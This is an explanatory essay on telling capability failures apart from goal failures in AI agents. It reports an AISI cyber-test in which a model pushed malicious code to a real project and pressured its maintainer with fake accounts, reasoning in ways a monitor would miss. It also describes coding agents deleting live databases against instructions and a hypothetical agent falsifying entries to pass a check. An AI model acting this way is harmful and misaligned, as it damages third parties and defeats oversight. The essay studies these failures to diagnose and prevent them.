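### Replaying a failure with one fact changed

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

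In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. In August, UK AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

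Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode to find out. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the code and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator produced the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

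If the model had attacked out of ignorance, enough evidence should have stopped it. After about four additions of evidence, most of its answers to a separate question described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But even after 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be about 3 to 31 percent.

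So evidence that a real person would be harmed made no visible difference, whereas a direct prohibition prevented most attacks. This makes simple ignorance a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues propose "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file.

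When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should produce some errors in each direction.

That last point is weaker than it looks. Targets in hacking exercises are usually simulated, so even an unbiased reasoner would lean toward that conclusion. The researchers also knew the maintainer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for the true answer. The comparison between models is better evidence because they all faced the same situation.

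Another problem is that replays are themselves simulations, so a model that called its surroundings simulated was right, even though Mythos 5 had been wrong about this in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it suspected a simulation too often.

They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly mentioned practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier, so a lack of skill may have hidden a bad disposition. Opus 5.5's record is also hard to interpret, because recent Anthropic models often suspected they were in an alignment test.

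### Asking the model separately

Asking a model a separate question tests whether it can work out the relevant fact. If it can't, missing knowledge may explain the failure. If it answers correctly but still acts wrongly, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or failing to use an ability it has, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

In the AISI replays, six of seven models often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

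Asking a model a question can also prompt a thought it would not otherwise have had. Among runs in which a model attacked, 11 to 57 percent included explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may never have considered the possibility of harm. Its answer in a separate conversation shows what it can work out when asked, which may differ from what it was considering when it acted.

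One could separate these cases by asking the model the same question during the task, just before the harmful step. If the model then stops, it probably had an ability it wasn't using. If it answers correctly and attacks anyway, it more likely has a goal that outweighs the harm.

### Reading internal states

Scores for behaviour mix ability with goals, since an agent that is bad at mazes can look as if it has no preference about where it ends up. Arghal and colleagues therefore decoded gpt-oss-20b's internal map. Their decoder identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but was poor at locating walls.

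In mazes with few walls, 88 percent of wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, compared with 37 percent in the densest mazes. False beliefs about position may therefore explain many mistakes in open mazes, even allowing for chance matches. In dense mazes, most mistakes need another explanation, such as poor planning or walls that the decoder missed.

A second decoder predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 66 percent of the time when it used activity from after the model had reasoned, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most about 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

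A reliable plan decoder would be very useful for diagnosis, because a plan that leads to the wrong square suggests a wrong goal, while one that heads for the right square but runs into a wall suggests a lack of skill. At 7 percent, the decoded plans are too unreliable for this.

Decoders can also find information that a network holds but doesn't use. Editing one layer at a time didn't change the model's moves, but editing every layer at once did, at certain points in the text. So the model uses such information somewhere, though perhaps not where the decoder reads it.

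### Labelling transcripts

When thousands of runs fail, researchers can't test each one by hand, so they often have a language model read the transcripts and assign a cause. Trinh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to sort their 3,600 failed runs into problems of tool use, logic and alignment, with subtypes of each. They report that the judge agreed with itself from one round of labelling to another, with a kappa of 0.928. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

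κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two sets of labels match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

High agreement between two rounds by the same judge shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its labels are correct. Suppose a judge labelled every run that ended in an error message as a tool-use failure, every other run under 20 steps as a logic failure, and the rest as alignment failures. Its kappa with itself would be 1, although its labels would give almost no information about causes. Trinh and colleagues had people review random samples, and revised the judge's instructions until the reviewers found no systematic disagreement. But they don't report how often the reviewers and the judge agreed.

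Sorting failures into these categories can also involve assuming their cause. In one run, GPT-5.4 was asked for mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. This counts as an alignment failure because the agent changed the goal, but it could equally have overlooked the word "mentorship".

Another label covers agents that submit an answer despite clear evidence that it is wrong. On database tasks, it accounted for 45 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment failures (nine of 20 runs) when the model had no way to ask for help, and it is unclear what else the model should have done in those runs. The label is easier to defend when the model could ask for help, and it still accounted for 40 percent of the failures there.

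*ConflictBench* provides better evidence about its judge, because Zhao and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human ones. When an agent fails to save people, the judge, GPT-5, assesses the agent's reasoning and actions to label whether it was trying to save them. This changes scores most for weak planners such as GPT-4o-mini, which reached a good outcome in 35 percent of scenarios but counted as aligned in 47 percent. In scenarios where agents had an incentive to deceive people, most models' two scores were nearly the same, which suggests that those failures were mostly deliberate.

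On 100 runs, the judge matched the human labels 89 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. These figures imply chance agreement of about 66 percent, so the judge made roughly two thirds of the possible improvement on that. This is reasonably good, but the remaining errors matter when differences are small. With video, GPT-5 saved people in 70.1 percent of scenarios and counted as aligned in 75.6 percent. If the judge mislabelled 11 percent of the failed runs, all in the same direction, that would account for about 3.3 points of the 5.5-point gap.

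Mavali and colleagues checked their judge's labels against the files that agents had or hadn't created, and the two matched 95.3 percent of the time. This is a strong check on what the agents did, though it doesn't verify the judge's explanation of why they did it.

Judges that infer motives rely heavily on the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning is incomplete evidence. A model may leave out a consideration that affected its action, so its silence about harm doesn't prove that it failed to recognise any. It may also write a justification for something it was going to do anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The judge in *ConflictBench* has the same weakness, since an agent could express concern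 for people and then fail on purpose.

### Diagnosing an imagined failure

Suppose a company asks an agent to "make this month's accounts balance", but one invoice is missing from the records. The agent changes an unrelated entry so that the totals match, and the accounts then pass an automatic check. The agent may have been unable to find the invoice, it may have learned to satisfy checks, it may have taken the request literally, or it may have been able to search the archive but not tried.

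The company runs the tests on a copy of its system so they can't do any damage, and starts with the ones that take the least effort. It confirms that the tools were working and repeats the task 20 times. The agent alters an entry in 16 of the runs, so the failure wasn't a fluke.

Next, the company clarifies the instruction. The agent must find the cause of the difference, change nothing without an invoice to support it, and report the problem if it can't find one. Alterations fall from 16 of 20 runs to 6. The original wording evidently caused a large share of the alterations, but some still occur with the clear instruction.

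The company then makes the task easier by putting the missing invoice in the first folder the agent opens. The agent records it correctly in all 20 runs, so it doesn't alter entries when the honest solution is easy to reach, but it might still be unable or unwilling to search further. When the company asks it only to find the invoice in the archive, it succeeds 18 times out of 20. Searching might be harder in the middle of a larger task, but the agent clearly has most of the skill.

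To find out what prompts the remaining alterations, the company takes the six failed runs and replays each one ten times from just before the change:

| Replay | Entry altered |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 48 of 60 |
| Agent told that the invoice is in the archive | 41 of 60 |
| Automatic check switched off | 9 of 60 |

Telling the agent where to look makes little difference, so ignorance isn't the main cause. Switching off the check makes a large difference, which suggests that the agent is trying to satisfy it. In a separate conversation, the agent says that nobody should change an entry without an invoice, so it knows the rule, at least when asked. In the transcripts, it mostly calls the change a "correction", which could be either an honest mistake or an excuse.

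The vague instruction explains most of the original failures. The rest seem to come from both a learned tendency to satisfy the check and the agent's failure to fully use its ability to search. The company can rewrite the instruction and have the software reject any change that has no invoice attached. It doesn't yet need to train the agent further or decode its internal states, which would cost more.

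If the agent had found the invoice in only 5 of the 20 separate searches, and had altered entries just as often with the check switched off, the company would have had good reason to start by improving the agent's search ability instead.

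## Whether lack of skill is the milder danger

Many safety researchers worry more about agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal than about agents that lack a skill. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its abilities can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas one that loses them can only have accidents. The agent that visits coloured spheres fits this pattern. It only got stuck when its view was flipped, but it did worse than chance when it skilfully followed the wrong partner. Mikulik adds that a capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down.

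A commenter on Mikulik's essay suggested another reason to worry less about inability: it should go away as systems get larger, while wrong goals should become more harmful. The commenter gave no data, but the idea is plausible because developers are always trying to make their systems more capable.

### A better planner with a biased reward

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains how the same improvement can affect the two failures differently. It considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the state that follows an action, and a learned reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts the reward in that state. The agent carries out the plan with the highest predicted reward. A better transition model should make the agent less likely to act incompetently in new situations. But if the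 reward model is biased, better predictions may also help the agent reach the wrong goal.

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward model gives 10 points when no dirt is visible and subtracts 1 for each minute of work. Its designers actually want the dirt gone. Vacuuming takes six minutes, and pushing the dirt under the rug takes two:

| Transition model | Predicted score for vacuuming | Predicted score for using the rug | Robot's choice |
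|---|---|---|---|
| Poor: expects the dirt to spill out again | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | Vacuum |
| Accurate: expects the dirt to stay hidden | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Rug |

The first robot cleans properly only because it is wrong about the rug. More accurate predictions might also stop it from catching its wheels in a lamp cable, so its owner could see fewer accidents and not notice the dirt under the rug. If the reward model gave points only for removing dirt, hiding dirt there would score −2 with either transition model.

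The argument shows that better prediction can make matters worse, but not how often. In a room without a rug, better prediction would probably just help.

### What an incapable agent can still do

Getting stuck is harmless in a game, but an agent with access to a company's records can do a lot of damage with a single mistake. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

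Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but its cause is much less certain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results and had ignored an instruction to wait for approval. That explanation came afterward and may not describe what led to the deletion. The agent may not have identified the database as live, or it may have given finishing the job more weight than the freeze. Lemkin was also unsure whether the agent had made up its claim about recovery or had no information about that option.

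A similar accident in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company described it. Crane gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software for car-rental firms. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test version of the system when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command to the hosting company, Railway. Nine seconds later, the live database and its most recent backups were gone.

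In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf that the token gave access to the customer's whole account. The command took effect immediately, whereas the same deletion through Railway's website would have been delayed by 48 hours. Railway later recovered all the data. The two companies disagree about who was at fault. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the website didn't make the choice obvious.

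The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. If that is true, the loss of the live data was a competence failure, because it resulted from a false belief about what the command would do. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and by Crane's account it had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. So it may also have learned to put finishing a task ahead of such rules.

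A less capable agent would probably have stopped at the login problem. This one did damage because it was good at finding tokens and writing commands but bad at judging what those commands would delete. The argument that incapable agents do little harm is strongest when an agent loses all its abilities at once, but agents often lose only some.

Accidents may become more common as agents improve. Suppose an agent manages to reach a dangerous control with probability c and misjudges what the control does with probability 1 − c. If the two are independent, the chance of an accident is c(1 − c), which is 9 percent when c is 0.1, 25 percent when c is 0.5 and 9 percent when c is 0.9. Real abilities won't improve this neatly, but agents of middling ability could well be the most dangerous.

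### Driverless cars and school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Companies seldom publish a specific cause for a robot's mistakes, but Waymo did so in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that covered 3,067 vehicles.

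Waymo had designed a feature that kept its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After a new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and should move. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped took priority. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

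This resembles Ngo and colleagues' planner, since a change in prediction exposed a problem with the car's priorities. But Waymo didn't say whether the new predictions were more accurate. If the cars really were in the way, they predicted correctly but had the wrong priorities. If they weren't, they misread the scene, and the new priority only keeps that mistake from affecting what they do at school buses.

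The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, the regulator began reviewing the fix because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator hasn't yet determined what caused the later incidents. Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

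At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026 and sent a query to a human remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Requesting help was a sensible response to uncertainty, and changing the car's priorities would not have corrected the human's answer.

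### What a robot should do and what it could do

Robots that take on any household task will have many more ways to cause harm. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment as a question of whether the people affected think a robot should do something, rather than whether it can.

The distinction is useful but easy to blur, as one of the paper's examples shows. A robot plans to pick up a bag of chips and crushes the chips by gripping too hard. The paper classifies this as misaligned action because the result goes against what people want. But if the robot was trying to grip gently, it had the right aim and lacked the skill.

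A robot that can do more may also do more harm through ignorance. Asked to clean a kitchen, it might mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. This could happen without a bad goal if the robot can open the bottles but doesn't know that the chemicals react. The paper therefore recommends safety metrics that account for how severe each failure is, since an ordinary success rate would count releasing toxic gas and dropping a spoon as one failure each.

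### Whether inability shrinks

Newer agents usually fail less often at a given task. But the total harm depends on more than the failure rate:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average damage per failure

As agents improve, people use them more and trust them with more valuable things. Waymo's recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If these figures roughly track the size of the fleet, each car would need to fail about a third less often to keep the total number of failures constant.

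More training doesn't remove every inability. KataGo remained vulnerable to new ring attacks after its developers trained it on earlier ones. A robot that can't smell may serve spoiled milk no matter how well it has learned to pour.

Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. They found that errors vary more when models reason or act for longer, and they also give two theoretical reasons. The first is that very few of the possible systems that could produce text or actions would consistently optimise a single objective. This reason is weak, because very few possible networks can write working software either, and training still produces some that do. The second reason, that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them, is stronger.

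However, they also worry that faulty objectives will come to dominate where developers specify the training objective badly. In their terms,

error = (b_train + b_spec)² + variance

where b_spec is the part of the bias that comes from a faulty objective and b_train is the rest. Suppose b_train is 0.3, b_spec is 0.1 and the variance is 0.24, so the error is 0.40. If a more capable model reduces b_train and the variance to zero, the error falls to 0.01, and all of it comes from the faulty objective.

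The researchers believe that the objectives in their own tasks were not seriously misspecified, so their experiments can't show how much harm faulty objectives would cause elsewhere. An "industrial accident" can also be severe, since an accident at a chemical plant can kill thousands of people without anyone intending it.

### Misunderstanding what people want

Critics of Christiano's split point out that some failures of competence could also be urgent. An AI that is trying to help might misunderstand what people value. It might give people new powers faster than they can learn to use them wisely, or persuade them with an argument it wrongly believes. The results could be disastrous even though the AI would count as aligned in Christiano's sense.

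Defenders reply that a well-motivated AI would realise that it should help people work out their values, and would avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they had. But realising this is much easier than doing it. Deciding which actions are irreversible also requires some understanding of what people value. For example, an assistant might scan a family's old letters and shred the originals, thinking this is reversible because it can print new copies, even though the family would consider the originals irreplaceable.

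The critics are right that calling a problem one of competence doesn't make it less urgent, but their argument doesn't show that well-meaning mistakes are as likely as wrong goals. Defenders expect an AI that accepts correction to ask before doing anything drastic, which should prevent many such mistakes, provided people can see what is wrong with the plan.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another, or make it worse:

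| Cause | Suitable remedy | Risk if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Wider training, including rare events and recovery from mistakes; better sensors | An agent with a wrong goal pursues it more capably |
| Errors that vary | Several attempts, or checks before acting | A majority vote reinforces a mistake that most attempts share |
| Wrong learned goal | Training in situations where the intended goal and its rival require different actions | An agent that lacks the skill may still fail |
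| Faulty reward or instruction | A corrected reward, instruction or order of priorities | The agent has a better target but still can't reach it |

Wider training is harder for robots than for game-playing agents. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues note that developers mostly collect demonstrations of experts succeeding, although a robot also needs to learn from failures and dangerous situations. Recording these can put people at risk, and a learned simulator is unreliable for events unlike those in its training data. A robot could instead hand control to a person when it is unsure, but if it asks too often, it may overwhelm the people who answer.

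Limits on irreversible actions help whatever causes the failure. After the accidents, Replit separated its test databases from live ones, and Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by direct command. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor got the files back because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

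Such limits have to cover every route to the action. The PocketOS agent avoided Railway's delay by using a route that didn't have one, and an agent with a wrong goal might look for such routes deliberately. Crane argues that the systems controlling access should enforce the limits, and that written instructions can't be the only safeguard because a model may disregard them.

The cost of a wrong diagnosis affects how sure developers need to be. Suppose a company has an agent whose failures cost it 10 units a year, and it can afford either more skills training or a change to the reward. It estimates the yearly losses after each remedy as follows:

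| Remedy | If the agent lacks a skill | If it has a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| More skills training | 2 | 50 |
| Changed reward | 10 | 2 |

If q is the probability of a wrong goal, the expected loss is 2 + 48q with more skills training and 10 − 8q with a changed reward. Skills training is the better choice only if q is below 1/7, or about 14 percent. The company should therefore change the reward unless it is fairly confident that the cause is a missing skill, even if it thinks that cause is the more likely one. If it first restricts the agent's access so that losses can't exceed 10 units a year, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and it can treat whichever cause is more likely.
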